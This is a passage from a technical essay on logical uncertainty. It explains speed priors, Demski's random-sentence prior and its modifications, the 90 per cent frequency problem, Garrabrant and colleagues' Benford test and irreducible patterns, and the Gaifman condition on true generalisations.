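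Charlie Steiner pointed out in the same discussion that rewarding speed alone favours a table that stores the known answers. A table of a million answers takes about a million bits and gives no guidance on the next one. Penalising only the logarithm of the running time helps. Trial division on the first million numbers takes fewer than 10^9 steps, which adds 30 bits to the 300-bit program, so its total is far smaller than the table's. For halting answers the table eventually has the smaller total, because the running time of the counting program grows so fast that even its logarithm exceeds the length of the table.

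Because of the same logarithm, a speed prior penalizes slow programs too little for an agent with limited computing power. Suppose each bit in a sequence records whether a number near 10^100 has an even number of prime factors. Trial division may take 10^50 steps per number, far more than any computer could perform, but the speed prior penalizes it by only about 166 bits for this. A coin-toss hypothesis loses one bit on every answer, so after a few hundred known answers the agent would give trial division more weight, and its next credence would depend on a calculation it can't finish.

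## How can a simplicity prior be placed on logical theories?

In Solomonoff's M, the twin prime conjecture is one bit in a long sequence, and nothing in M's definition ties that bit to the bits for the conjecture's consequences. Demski's prior supplies those ties by drawing whole sentences at random and checking them against each other. Hahn thought it came closest to what the MIRI workshop wanted. The workshop had settled on four rough requirements, where S is the set of sentences that a mathematician has in memory:

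1. A program can compute the credences from S, and can quickly approximate the effect of conditioning on a new axiom.
2. As S grows to take in the whole language, the credences approach coherent limits, whatever order the sentences arrive in.
3. Any sentence of length ℓ that logic doesn't rule out has a credence of at least 2^(−ℓ).
4. An agent that learns that 90 per cent of a list of sentences are true has a credence of about 0.9 in each of them, unless logic dictates otherwise.

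The third requirement limits how much evidence an agent can need. If a 40-bit sentence starts with a credence of at least 2^(−40), evidence that favours it by a factor of 2^40 will bring it to at least about even odds. No evidence can raise a credence that starts at 0.

Short sentences matter in Demski's prior because they tend to come up early, when they can still rule out longer ones. This does not make short sentences more likely to be true, since the negation of a short sentence is also short, and one of the two is false.

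### Drawing a theory at random

In Hahn's version, the process goes as follows:

1. Draw a sentence at random, with probability proportional to 2^(−length).
2. If the sentence contradicts the sentences kept so far, discard it. Otherwise keep it.
3. Repeat forever.

The credence in a sentence is the probability that the process keeps it at some point. Demski's 2012 paper gets its weights from a random grammar that builds each sentence symbol by symbol, which also makes long sentences rare. Hahn's version skips sentences that already follow from those it has kept, which reduces the number of draws without changing any credence.

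Demski proves that these credences are coherent. The sentences kept in a run never contradict each other, so at least one of φ and "not φ" is always still admissible. Each has a fixed chance of coming up at every draw, so with probability 1 the run eventually keeps one of them and rejects the other from then on.

Each run therefore eventually decides every sentence one way or the other without contradiction. A theorem contradicts nothing the run has kept, so every run eventually keeps it and its credence is 1. If A implies B, a run that has kept A can't keep "not B", so it eventually keeps B, and B's credence is at least as high as A's. The credence that one of several mutually exclusive sentences is true is the sum of their credences, because no run keeps two of them.

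### An example with two atomic sentences

Suppose the language has two atomic sentences, A and B, and S contains only A, B, "if A then B" and their negations. Suppose also that A, B and their negations are each 3 bits long, and the other two sentences are each 5 bits long. Each short sentence is then four times as likely to be drawn first as each long one, so the probabilities are 4/18 for each short sentence and 1/18 for each long one.

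If the first draw is A, then drawing B or "if A then B" makes B true, and drawing the negation of either makes B false. These two pairs have equal weight, so B is true half the time. The other three short sentences also leave the remaining atom at even odds, so the runs that start with a short sentence give 4/18 to each of the four combinations of truth values for A and B.

The remaining 2/18 of the probability is split unevenly. Drawing the negation of "if A then B" immediately makes A true and B false. Drawing "if A then B" leaves three combinations, with chances of 3/8 that both are true, 3/8 that both are false, and 1/4 that only B is true.

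| Combination | Demski's prior | After conditioning on "if A then B" | With "if A then B" kept from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both true | 0.243 | 0.337 | 0.375 |
| only A true | 0.278 | 0 | 0 |
| only B true | 0.236 | 0.327 | 0.250 |
| both false | 0.243 | 0.337 | 0.375 |

The agent's credence in A starts at 0.52. It falls to 0.34 when the agent learns that A implies B, because this rules out the most probable combination, A true and B false. If the agent then learns that B is true, its credence in A rises to 0.51. Pólya described this pattern for conjectures with a confirmed consequence, and here it follows from the random draws.

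The credence in A starts slightly above 1/2 and the credence in B slightly below only because S contains "if A then B" and not "if B then A". Adding "if B then A" and its negation to S, at the same lengths, would bring both credences to exactly 1/2.

The last two columns differ, so starting with an axiom among the kept sentences is not the same as conditioning on it. An agent that accepts Peano arithmetic has to choose between the two, but it may be unable to condition. Peano arithmetic has infinitely many axioms, because it states the principle of induction separately for each property its language can express. If the prior gives probability 0 to all the axioms being true together, applying Bayes' rule would mean dividing by zero.

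### Searching for contradictions

No program can carry out the second step exactly, because no program can always tell whether a set of sentences is consistent. Demski's sampler replaces the exact test with a search that runs for a limited time t. To estimate the credence in A, it starts with t = 1 and with two counts, "yes" and "no", both at 1. It then repeats these steps:

1. Start with an empty list.
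2. Draw a sentence, add it to the list, and look for a contradiction for time t. If the search finds one, remove the sentence.
3. Go back to step 2 until the list contains A or "not A", then add 1 to "yes" or "no" accordingly.
4. Increase t by 1.

The estimate is the share of "yes". (Demski's printed code stops as soon as A comes up, even if the search has just rejected it, but his description makes clear that only a kept sentence should count.)

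Every contradiction has a proof of some finite length, so a long enough search will find it. As t grows, undetected contradictions spoil a smaller share of the runs, and the estimate approaches the true credence.

This can take a very long time. Suppose A contradicts itself, but the search needs 10^12 steps to discover this, and until then the sampler keeps A about as often as "not A". The estimate stays near 1/2 for the first 10^12 runs. Every later run counts as a "no", but the old counts remain, so the estimate is still about 1/4 after 2 × 10^12 runs and takes 5 × 10^13 runs to fall to 1 per cent. No computable rule gives a sufficient number of runs for every sentence. The credences are therefore computable only in the limit, and no coherent credences for Peano arithmetic are computable in the ordinary sense.

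A time-limited search may also quickly refute both the list with A added and the list with "not A" added, without having found the contradiction that must already be in the list. Neither A nor "not A" can then be added. To avoid this, the test in *Inductive Coherence*, by Garrabrant and colleagues, also rejects any list that would leave some sentence without an admissible answer.

### Theorems whose proofs are too long

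If the kept sentences include the axioms of Peano arithmetic, checking cases of Goldbach's conjecture does not change any of the exact prior's probabilities. "28 is a sum of two primes" is a theorem, so its probability is already 1. Only an approximation that has not yet done these calculations can be updated on their results.

Demski thought that approximations like his sampler would handle this well. He argued that if a theorem's proof is too long to find in the time available, the approximation treats the theorem exactly like an unprovable sentence. The theorem's probability then depends on how well it fits the evidence, given the logical connections found so far. Credence in a general claim should therefore tend to rise as more of its instances turn out true, even if the claim has a proof that nobody could find in time.

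Conditioning on true instances might raise the credence in a general claim. Suppose one run in 1,000 keeps the general claim early, and the other runs decide each instance by a fair coin flip. Conditioning on ten true instances leaves all the runs of the first kind and about one in 1,024 of the others, so the credence rises from 0.001 to about 0.5.

Demski's claim is informal, and he says making it precise would require further assumptions about the approximation. Real runs may also keep sentences such as "this holds for every number up to a million", which predict the same ten instances. He concedes that the credence in the general claim need not approach 1, even with unlimited instances.

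Convergence in the limit doesn't establish Demski's claim about how his sampler behaves, though the claim may be true. A sampler can converge and still assign any credence to a theorem until its search reaches the proof.

### Christiano's entropy proposal

At the workshop Paul Christiano suggested choosing the credences by optimisation instead of random draws. Among all coherent credences on S, the agent would take those that maximise a weighted *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty:

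−Σ 2^(−length of φ) · P(φ) · log P(φ), summed over every φ in S

Hahn's note omits the minus sign, but without it the formula would reward certainty. If a sentence and its negation have equal length, the sum of their two terms is largest when both credences are 1/2. Short sentences have larger weights, so staying neutral matters more for them than for long ones.

Hahn calls this version naive, and the two-atom example shows why. Credences of 1/2 in A, B and "if A then B" are compatible, and they maximise the total because each sentence and its negation then contribute as much as they can. But "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so that case has probability 1/2, which is all of A's probability. The agent is therefore certain, without evidence, that A and B are not both true. Adding "A and B" and its negation to S would prevent this, so the credences depend heavily on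 which sentences the agent has in memory.

Christiano developed his approach in *Non-omniscience, probabilistic inference, and metamathematics*. According to MIRI's *New report* (2014), he wanted a tractable algorithm that relaxes logical consistency enough for a bounded reasoner but still allows useful inferences. *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Logical Probabilities* explains that the agent starts from rough weights based on length, then finds the credences closest to them that satisfy a finite list of consistency conditions. One condition is that the credences in a sentence and its negation add up to 1, so a long sentence that the agent knows nothing about still gets 1/2. The weights matter only when there are more than two options and their descriptions differ in length.

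An agent can make such a scheme tractable by storing only its credences in single sentences and in pairs of sentences. For 1,000 sentences this takes about half a million numbers, whereas a full probability distribution needs one for each of 2^1000 combinations of truth values. But after learning C, the agent needs a new credence in "D and E", and calculating it requires the credence in "C and D and E", which the agent hasn't stored.

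*A tractable interpretable formulation of approximate conditioning for pairwise specified probability distributions* examines ways to fill this gap. Treating the truth values as if they came from a bell curve gives simple formulas and the right updated credence for each single sentence, but the method can fail at the next update. Suppose three sentences each have credence 1/3 and almost certainly exclude one another. The formulas then keep the sum of the three truth values at about 1, so if the agent finds out that two of the sentences are true after all, its credence in the third becomes about −1. The post suggests other distributions that avoid this.

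### Drawing programs instead of sentences

Benja Fallenstein, Demski and Scott Garrabrant later modified Demski's prior so that each draw is a random program instead of a sentence. The program prints a possibly infinite list of sentences. The process adds the whole list if it is consistent with the sentences kept so far, and otherwise discards it all.

A single draw can now add an infinite list of axioms, because a short program can print all the induction axioms one after another. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* describes this as the main advance over the original, since it gives Peano arithmetic a positive probability. Long sentences with a simple pattern also get a higher guaranteed credence. If a 200-bit program prints a consistent sentence a million bits long and nothing else, that sentence is guaranteed a credence of at least 2^(−200), instead of only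 2^(−1,000,000).

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that the approximation can assign high credence to some theorems before it finds their proofs. Suppose a very slow program always doubles its result before it stops. For each n, "the program returns an even number on input n" is then a theorem, but the calculation that proves it may be far too long to carry out. A fast program can still list these sentences. At stage n, the approximation draws 2^n random programs and runs each for 2^n steps, so as n grows it becomes almost certain to draw the one that prints the list. By then it has also had time to discard the earlier draws that conflict with the list. The credence at stage n in the nth sentence therefore approaches 1, even if the proofs grow much faster than the approximation can search.

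They prove a similar result for pairs of equivalent sentences. If a fast program lists the pairs, the credences in the two members of the nth pair get closer together as n grows, however long the proofs of equivalence become. Vanessa Kosoy knew of no such guarantee for M.

This improves on convergence one sentence at a time, but an agent still can't tell from it how large n has to be. The approximation also takes far too much computation to be practical. Even at stage 10 it uses about a million random bits, and computing a credence exactly means averaging over every possible setting of them.

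### An objection from coin tosses

Demski sketched an argument that his modified prior, although it draws random programs, learns from ordinary data much less well than M does. In 2012 he had conjectured that even his original prior, applied to bit sequences, would need at most a constant multiple of the evidence that M′2 needs.

Suppose the agent has seen 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads 30 per cent of the time. Most programs that predict every toss have been wrong at least once. The most successful kind uses its random input to simulate a 30 per cent coin, but only about 2^(−881) of random inputs make such a program match all 1,000 tosses.

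But a program in the modified prior can print its sentences in any order and omit any of them. Some programs print nothing about the first 1,000 tosses and start with the next one. No toss has contradicted them, so they lose weight only for the bits needed to describe the number 1,000, a few dozen at most, and for a fixed overhead. They therefore have vastly more weight than the programs that predicted those tosses, and they determine the agent's next credence even though they don't reflect the 30 per cent. M avoids this because its programs must print every bit in order.

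Demski admitted a gap in the argument. He considered programs that predict every toss and programs that predict none of the past ones, but he couldn't rule out that programs predicting only some tosses would rescue the prior. He thought this very unlikely, since any program that tries to learn must make predictions and risk being wrong. He also expected a similar argument to work against his original prior.

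### Demski's prior and the first three requirements

Demski's original prior meets the third requirement if the weights 2^(−length) add up to at most 1, as they do when no sentence's code is the beginning of another's. A sentence of length ℓ then has at least a 2^(−ℓ) chance of being drawn first, and the process keeps any first draw that doesn't contradict itself or the axioms. If the weights add up to more than 1, the prior can fail the requirement. Changing the lengths in the two-atom example from 3 and 5 bits to 1 and 3 would leave the credences the same, but B's 0.48 would be below the required 1/2.

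Hahn considers the second requirement clearly met too. A run needs, on average, at most about a million draws to decide a 20-bit sentence. Once the sentences still missing from S have a total weight below 2^(−40), the chance that any of them would have come up during those draws is less than one in a million, so adding them in any order can hardly change the credence.

The prior does worst on the first requirement. A program can compute the credences if S is finite and only contradictions with proofs inside S count, but Hahn saw no quick way to do it. Conditioning on a new axiom is harder still, because an agent that conditions by sampling has to discard every run that rejects the axiom. If the axiom had a credence of 2^(−30), only about one run in a billion would be usable. One participant in the discussion of *Results from MIRI's December workshop* found simplicity priors too complicated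 to analyse easily.

For the whole language, the credences are computable only in the limit. A variant called the Eisenstat prior, the starting point of *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, avoids this by testing only for contradictions that follow from the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". A program can finish that test, so it can compute each credence to any chosen accuracy within a time known in advance. However, a theorem whose proof depends on "every" or "some" no longer automatically has a credence of 1. By the theorem of Mercier and colleagues, some loss of this kind is unavoidable, and in 2026 they still had no computable credences that follow the logical structure of arithmetic in a natural way.

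## Why can a simplicity prior misjudge single cases of a known frequency?

Demski's prior seems to fail the workshop's fourth requirement, that an agent should apply a known frequency to single cases. People often do this, for instance when they use the frequency of primes to judge whether one large number is prime. Hahn writes that the workshop spent most of its discussion making this requirement precise, and that Paul Christiano first noticed the problem with Demski's prior.

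### Ninety per cent of 10^100 statements

Christiano's example uses a symbol φ that appears in no axiom, so the statements φ(1), φ(2), φ(3) and so on are logically unrelated. The random process behind Demski's prior is as likely to draw φ(n) as its negation, so the agent starts with a credence of 1/2 in each statement. The agent then learns that exactly 90 per cent of the statements from φ(1) to φ(10^100) are true.

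On Hahn's account, the process now in effect settles each of about the first 2 × 10^99 statements by a fair coin toss. Half of them, or 10^99, come out false. That fills the quota of false statements, so the process has to make the other 8 × 10^99 true.

If the process came to the statements in random order, this would do no harm. Each statement would have a 20 per cent chance of being among the tosses and an 80 per cent chance of being among the rest, so its credence would be 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.9. But the process favours short sentences, so it almost always reaches φ(1) during the tosses, and the credence in φ(1) stays at about 0.5. (Hahn's note uses φ(0) here, which isn't on the list.) The same goes for large numbers with short descriptions. Hahn's example is

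c = ⌊7^(7^(7^7)) · π⌋ mod 10^100

This formula takes the last 100 digits of a whole number so large that no computer could find them. Nothing suggests that c is special. But its formula is short, so φ(c) also gets a credence of about 0.5.

The agent's credences must still average 0.9 over the whole list, because their sum is the expected number of true statements. The prior can satisfy this and still be badly wrong about every number with a short description, because fewer than 2^300 numbers, about one in 5 billion of those on the list, have a description under 300 bits. These are the numbers that people can name and ask about. If having a short description is unrelated to φ, about 90 per cent of the statements about these numbers are also true. An agent that sells a $1 ticket on each of a million such statements for 50 cents should expect to lose about $400,000.

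### Did Hahn condition correctly?

A reader of the workshop's results objected that this isn't conditioning. To condition on some evidence, one runs the process without it and then discards the runs in which the evidence is false. Without the evidence, the reader argued, the process tosses a fair coin for every φ(n), so all combinations of truth values are equally likely. Those with exactly 90 per cent true remain equally likely after the others are discarded, so by symmetry each φ(n) has probability 0.9. Hahn had instead assumed the 90 per cent before tossing any coins.

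Hahn replied that the evidence is itself a sentence, so the process can draw it too. Take three unrelated statements a, b and c, and let q be the sentence "exactly one of a, b and c is true". If the process draws them in the order a, b, c, q, the first three tosses give eight equally likely combinations of truth values and determine whether q is true. Three of the eight combinations make q true, and each of a, b and c is true in one of those three.

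Now suppose the order is a, q, b, c. The process tosses for a and then for q. If it keeps a and q, then b and c must be false. If it keeps "not a" and q, a toss decides which of b and c is true. So given q, a has probability 1/2, and b and c each have probability 1/4.

| Order of drawing | Probability of q | a, given q | b, given q | c, given q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, q | 3/8 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
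| a, b, q, c | 3/8 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| a, q, b, c | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| q, a, b, c | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Every row of the table conditions correctly, by discarding the runs in which q is false. The unequal credences arise when q comes up before the process has settled two of the three statements. They also require a to come up before b and c more often than not. If a, b and c were equally long, each would have probability 1/3 once we averaged over all the orders. (Hahn's reply gives a and q the smaller weights, but they need the larger ones to come up early.)

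On a list of 10^100 statements, nearly every run that survives the conditioning kept the 90 per cent sentence early. Compare the two ways in which that sentence can come out true:

- The process draws it while it is still undecided. Stating it takes a few hundred bits. At 300 bits, the chance that it is the very first draw is about 2^(−300).
- The process leaves it alone and tosses a fair coin for every statement on the list, and 90 per cent happen to come out true. The probability of this is about 2^(−0.53 × 10^100).

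The 0.53 is 1 minus 0.47, where 0.47 is the number of bits of information in one toss of a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time. The gap between the two probabilities is so large that even a sentence length of a million bits would hardly matter. So the reader understood conditioning correctly but wrongly assumed that all combinations of truth values start out equally likely.

### Rules that fit the frequency

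Demski still wasn't convinced that his prior had a problem. The process can also draw general rules, and some satisfy the 90 per cent condition exactly, such as "φ(n) is true unless n is divisible by 10" and "φ(n) is true when n is greater than 10^99 and false otherwise". When the agent learns the frequency, this eliminates rules with other frequencies and makes the matching ones much more probable. Demski thought that runs which keep only the frequency and set everything else at random were a narrow and unrepresentative subset.

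If such rules hold a share w of the weight and together give φ(c) a probability of 0.9, the agent's credence in φ(c) is 0.9w + 0.5(1 − w). This is 0.7 if w is a half and 0.86 if w is nine tenths. Neither side in the discussion estimated w. One consideration favours Hahn. Once a run has settled 40 short statements by tossing coins, the chance that the results are consistent with any particular rule about them is 2^(−40), or less than one in a trillion, while the 90 per cent sentence is still undecided.

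The discussion then turned to a harder case for Demski, in which the agent has seen a very large number of these statements and 90 per cent of them were true, but no simple rule picks out which ones. Will it give each new statement a credence of 0.9, or will statements with short descriptions get something closer to 0.5?

Demski answered that partial theories could fill the gap. One such theory says that φ(x) is true exactly when F(x) or G(x) is, and says nothing else about F and G. If F(x) and G(x) behave like two independent fair coins, φ(x) is true with probability 0.75, and more complicated combinations come close to 0.9. But he granted that the simpler cases might still end up nearer to 0.5. This could happen because the process may draw φ(x) itself before it draws F(x) or G(x). If these three statements and their negations are equally long, and no other sentence interferes, φ(x) comes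 out true with probability 2/3 rather than 3/4.

Hahn's 0.5 comes from a sketch that leaves out every sentence except the list and its frequency, so it is not a theorem about Demski's prior. Still, the example makes a good case that an agent's credence in φ(c) will depend on how briefly c can be described. Sometimes it should depend on this. If φ is false of exactly one number and a short rule picks that number out, numbers with short descriptions are more likely to be the exception. But when the agent has looked for a pattern in a great many cases and found none, it is hard to see why a short description should move its credence towards 0.5.

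### Learning a frequency and applying it

One participant in the workshop distinguished generalisation from specialisation. *Generalisation* goes from cases to a general claim, such as "φ is true of every odd number" or "φ is true of 90 per cent of the numbers up to 10 million". He thought most existing proposals, including Demski's, could do this. *Specialisation* goes from the general claim back to a case. If φ is true of every odd number, then φ(994,543) must be true. If we know only the 90 per cent figure, it is much less clear what to believe about φ(994,543), particularly if the statement also belongs to another list with a different frequency.

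Philosophers call specialisation *direct inference*, a term that *Random Worlds and Maximum Entropy* traces to Hans Reichenbach. That paper studies a method that handles it well. The method treats all possible worlds of a given size as equally likely, discards those that conflict with what the agent knows, and lets the size grow. If the agent knows only that an individual belongs to some class, the method treats the individual as a typical member. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* proves that if the frequency in the class lies between two bounds, so does the credence in the single case, provided that the method yields a credence at all. When an individual belongs to several classes, the method uses the most specific one.

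But an agent that counts worlds equally can't learn a frequency from cases, even though it applies a known one perfectly. If all combinations of truth values for φ(1), φ(2) and so on are equally likely, the statements are independent, so the agent could see a million true ones in a row and still give the next a credence of 1/2. The reader who objected to Hahn's conditioning was in effect assuming a prior of this kind.

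Other readers proposed similar changes. One suggestion was to assign truth values at random and discard inconsistent assignments. A participant replied that the resulting credences depend heavily on which sentences the agent has in memory and do not converge as the memory grows. Another suggestion was to draw every sentence in memory with equal probability. Christiano's statements would then come up in random order and receive probability 0.9, but the agent would lose the preference for simple theories that it relies on to generalise.

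### Repairs

Hahn lists three ideas from the workshop and calls none of them a complete proposal. Christiano's entropy function was mainly a response to the difficulty of computing Demski's prior. The idea Hahn found most promising for the 90 per cent problem is to change the evidence, so that the agent conditions on "a φ(i) chosen at random, with probability proportional to 2^(−length), is true with probability 90 per cent".

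This helps because the new evidence forces the weighted average of the credences to be 0.9, and the short statements count most in that average, so they can't all stay at 0.5. The original evidence forces only the plain average to be 0.9, and the short statements are too few to affect it. Hahn worried that the language can't express these weights, although he thought new symbols and an extended definition of coherence might make this possible. Requiring exactly 0.9 could also cause trouble, because if φ(1) alone carried more than 10 per cent of the weight, the agent would have to be certain that φ(1) was true. An agent that has learned only the unweighted frequency would also need some reason to believe the weighted one.

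Hahn's other idea uses compression. A thousand statements that are 90 per cent true, and otherwise patternless, contain only about 469 bits of information, so about 469 new sentences could encode them. If a fair coin decided whether each new sentence was true, most of the decoded statements would be true. Hahn suggested drawing whole groups of sentences at once, or favouring sentences that express more mathematics, and hoped that this would be enough to solve the problem.

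Demski's modified prior also behaves differently depending on whether the agent conditions on a sentence or adds it as an axiom. In *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior*, he argued that programs that make no predictions about past coin tosses would come to dominate the agent's credences. His follow-up, *Modified Demski Prior Problem*, retracts most of this. The argument holds if the agent adds each observed toss as an axiom. If the agent conditions instead, a program that makes no predictions about 1,000 tosses leaves them to later draws, which must get all 1,000 right. That program then loses weight about as fast as the others, and the agent can learn how often the coin lands heads.

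The original objection is still relevant to mathematics. Once a sampler finds a proof, it will naturally treat the theorem as settled, which amounts to adding it as an axiom. *Strict Dominance for the Modified Demski Prior* identifies this as the known forecasting problem of "sleeping experts", who may skip any round. It conjectures that an agent could avoid the problem by conditioning on what a theorem prover proves.

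### The Benford test

The axioms don't settle Christiano's statements, but a mathematician often has to guess at statements that they do settle. Scott Garrabrant, quoted in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), says that a common approach is to change the question by assuming logical omniscience and assigning probabilities only to independent sentences. He and his colleagues wanted a program that makes good guesses within a time limit.

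Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) argue in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* that if 25 per cent of questions of some kind have turned out true, a quick probability for another should be close to 0.25. Convergence in the limit doesn't ensure this, so they study the probabilities that a single program with a time limit gives to an infinite list of different sentences.

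The list uses powers of 3 that grow extremely fast. The first is 3^3 = 27, and the second is 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987. The third is a tower of exponents, 3^(3^(3^...)), with that many threes. Each later number comes from repeating the operation that produced the one before it. The nth sentence on the list is "the first digit of the nth number is a 1". The first two sentences are false, and probably nobody will ever know whether the third is true.

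Under *Benford's law*, the first digit in many collections of numbers is d with frequency log10(1 + 1/d), which is log10 2, or about 0.301, for the digit 1. The powers of 3 as a whole provably follow the law. Nobody has proved that the much sparser numbers on the list do, but Garrabrant and colleagues think it likely. A program passes the *Benford test* if its credence in the nth sentence approaches log10 2 as n grows. The test would work equally well with any other fast-growing sequence that follows the law.

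The program must find 0.301 without being given it, among all the other sentences of mathematics, since a programmer could otherwise pass the test by writing the number into the code. In an earlier forum version of the test, from *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, the nth number is a power of 10 whenever n is, so its first digit is 1 in those cases. A program that gave 0.301 to every sentence on that list would miss this easy pattern.

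The same series of posts includes a predictor modelled on Solomonoff induction. It passes a weaker test, in which the program can use the fact that only its answers to the Benford sentences count. A later post describes it as a failed attempt at the full test. The problem is probably the one Garrabrant described for M, that a hypothesis can do well enough on some bits to make up for repeated mistakes on others.

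### When a frequency is the best available answer

The preprint *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015), which includes the full proofs, defines the lists of sentences for which a program should settle on the frequency of true sentences as the probability of each one. Such a list is called an *irreducible pattern* with probability p. Every sentence on it must be provable or refutable in standard set theory, and a program must be able to recognise quickly whether a sentence is on it. There must also be no fast program that can pick out a part of the list where the frequency of true sentences differs noticeably from p.

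To make "noticeably" exact, let W be a program of K(W) bits that selects sentences from the list, and let r be the share of true sentences among the first m that it selects. There must be a constant c such that, for every W and every m from 3 upwards,

|r − p| < c · K(W) · √(log log m) / √m

The right-hand side shrinks as fast as the running average of coin tosses converges, whether or not the coin is fair. It allows larger deviations for longer programs, since among many complicated selections a few will look unusual by chance. A list that alternates between true and false has an overall frequency of 1/2 but is not an irreducible pattern, because a very short program can pick out all the true sentences. If a coin toss made each sentence true with probability p, the list would be an irreducible pattern with probability 1.

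For sentence number N, their algorithm compares candidate probabilities P. It uses two kinds of program, each at most log N bits long. A program X proposes a class of sentences that sentence N belongs to, and a program Y tries to show that the class is misleading by picking out some part of it that also contains N. A theorem prover then works through the sentences that both programs accept, in order, and stops at the first one it can't decide in time. If it has decided Q sentences and a share F of them are true, the score is the larger of

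K(X) and |F − P| · √Q / (K(Y) · √(log log Q))

Low scores are better. For each P and each Y, the algorithm finds the X with the lowest score. It then rates each P by the highest of these scores across all Y, and outputs the P with the lowest rating. In effect, it looks for a simple reference class that withstands attempts to divide it.

Suppose that N belongs to an irreducible pattern with probability p, and that Z is the program that recognises the pattern. If P is very close to p, choosing X = Z keeps the score below a fixed constant, because no Y picks out a part of the pattern with a noticeably different frequency. If P is wrong, choosing Y = Z eventually pushes the score above that constant for every X, because a long X scores high for its length and the mismatch for a short X grows as the prover decides more sentences. For a 50-bit Z and a P that is off by 0.1, the mismatch term is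 about 1.2 after a million decided sentences and about 113 after ten billion. The algorithm's answers therefore approach p along the whole pattern.

The procedure stops at the first undecided sentence because true sentences may be easier to prove than false ones are to refute, or the reverse. Suppose that 30 sentences in a class of 100 are true and have short proofs, while the other 70 are false and have very long refutations. A prover that skipped the hard sentences would at first decide only true ones.

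### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers every irreducible pattern in set theory, so it may also apply to twin primes. Near 10^50, the corrected random model predicts an average of about one twin prime pair in every 10,000 numbers. We can choose intervals that should contain one pair on average, among numbers far too large to search. If the pairs fall as randomly as the model suggests, about 63 per cent of these intervals contain at least one pair, and the algorithm's credences will approach 0.63 without anyone programming in the figure. This assumes that the intervals form an irreducible pattern, which nobody knows how to prove.

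The theorem guarantees much less about the twin prime conjecture itself. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the algorithm's credences in a sentence, its double negation, its quadruple negation and so on approach 1 if the sentence is provable and 0 if it is refutable. If the sentence is independent, the credences may not converge.

There is also no estimate of how long this takes. The algorithm can't consider a 50-bit program until N is above 2^50, and by then its time limit exceeds 10^75 steps. Garrabrant and colleagues say that the run-time isn't practical and that they aimed to show that a program could have the property at all.

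Lists that include undecidable sentences cause further difficulties. *Benford Test with Gaps* considers a list on which a third of the sentences are true, a third false and a third undecidable, in no detectable order. It might seem natural to ask for credences that approach 1/2, the frequency of truth among the decidable sentences. No program can always do this. Replace the nth sentence by "either the nth sentence is true, or this program gives a credence below 3/5 at least n times". There are two possibilities:

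- The program's credence is below 3/5 only finitely often. Then only finitely many sentences have changed, so the credences should still approach 1/2. But that would put them below 3/5 infinitely often.
- The credence is below 3/5 infinitely often. Then every sentence on the new list is true, including those that replaced false ones, unless the replacement is limited to the undecidable sentences.

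In both versions, at least two thirds of the statements on the list are true and none are undecidable, so the credences should end up at 2/3 or higher, but they repeatedly fall below 3/5.

The post therefore requires only that the credences on the original list end up between 1/3 and 2/3. According to the post, no algorithm known at the time met even this requirement.

The larger gap is that the algorithm doesn't enforce coherence, because it treats each sentence separately. The 2015 preprint raises the question of whether any program could pass the general test and also converge to coherent credences. *Benford Test with Gaps* suggests that one obstacle may be stopping at the first undecided sentence, which all the known solutions relied on.

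Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, describes the same conflict from MIRI's perspective. One simple method learned from patterns, so after enough digits of π it would assign equal probability to a distant digit being a 5 or a 3. Another followed logical relations, so its credences in mutually exclusive claims never added up to more than 1. Soares was surprised that the two methods did not fit together. Attempts to combine them led to logical induction. Garrabrant and colleagues proved a theorem about how it handles patternless frequencies, and also proved that it is coherent in the limit.

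## Can a computable agent come to believe every true generalisation?

The three agents who checked Goldbach's conjecture became confident at different rates, but each one's credence approached 1 as the checks went on. We naturally want the same for every true Π1 sentence. If a claim holds for every number, an agent that checks numbers forever should end up certain of it.

A computable agent can easily come to believe every true Π1 sentence if it treats each one separately. A program can give each Π1 sentence a credence of 1 and lower it to 0 if it finds a counterexample. In the limit, it is right about all of them. The program accepts generalisations far too readily and, more seriously, has no credences in any other sentences. A coherent agent's credences in Π1 sentences must fit with its credences in all other sentences.

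Becoming certain of every true Π1 sentence would be useful, because an agent would then come to believe that the axioms it adopted are consistent, if they are. For example, "Peano arithmetic never leads to a contradiction" is a Π1 sentence, because a computer can check whether any given list of sentences is a proof of 0 = 1. Peano arithmetic can't prove this sentence, but the agent would come to believe it anyway.

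### A counterexample beyond every number

Under Demski's prior, the credence in some true generalisations stays below 1 however many cases the agent checks. Suppose the agent starts with Peano arithmetic among its kept sentences, and let φ be a true Π1 sentence that the axioms can't prove, such as the consistency of Peano arithmetic. Each case of φ already has credence 1, so checking it changes nothing. But "not φ" is consistent with the axioms, so the random process can keep it. If "not φ" is ℓ bits long, it has at least a 2^(−ℓ) chance of being the first draw, so the credence in φ can't exceed 1 − 2^(−ℓ).

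That is only an upper limit. φ and "not φ" are about equally long, so the process is about as likely to draw one as the other, and the actual credence may be closer to 1/2.

A consistent theory can prove every case of φ and also prove the negation of φ. Any consistent theory has a model, so there is a structure in which the axioms hold and φ has a counterexample. The cases of φ for 0, 1, 2 and so on all hold in this structure, because the axioms prove them, so the counterexample must be an extra element c that is larger than all of these numbers. It has a predecessor c − 1, which has a predecessor c − 2, and no finite number of such steps leads down to 0.

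Logicians call this a *non-standard model*. Peano arithmetic can't exclude it because its language is *first-order*, which means that its sentences can generalise over all numbers but can't express that every number is a finite number of steps from 0. Demski therefore thought that some permanent doubt about generalisations fitted the meaning of first-order sentences, though he found it undesirable in other cases. Arithmetic looks like one of those cases, because a mathematician who asks whether Goldbach's conjecture is true is asking about 4, 6, 8 and so on, not c.

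### The Gaifman condition

Haim Gaifman's work of 1964 contains a condition that forbids such hidden counterexamples:

P(for every n, T(n)) = the limit, as N grows, of P(T(0) and T(1) and ... and T(N))

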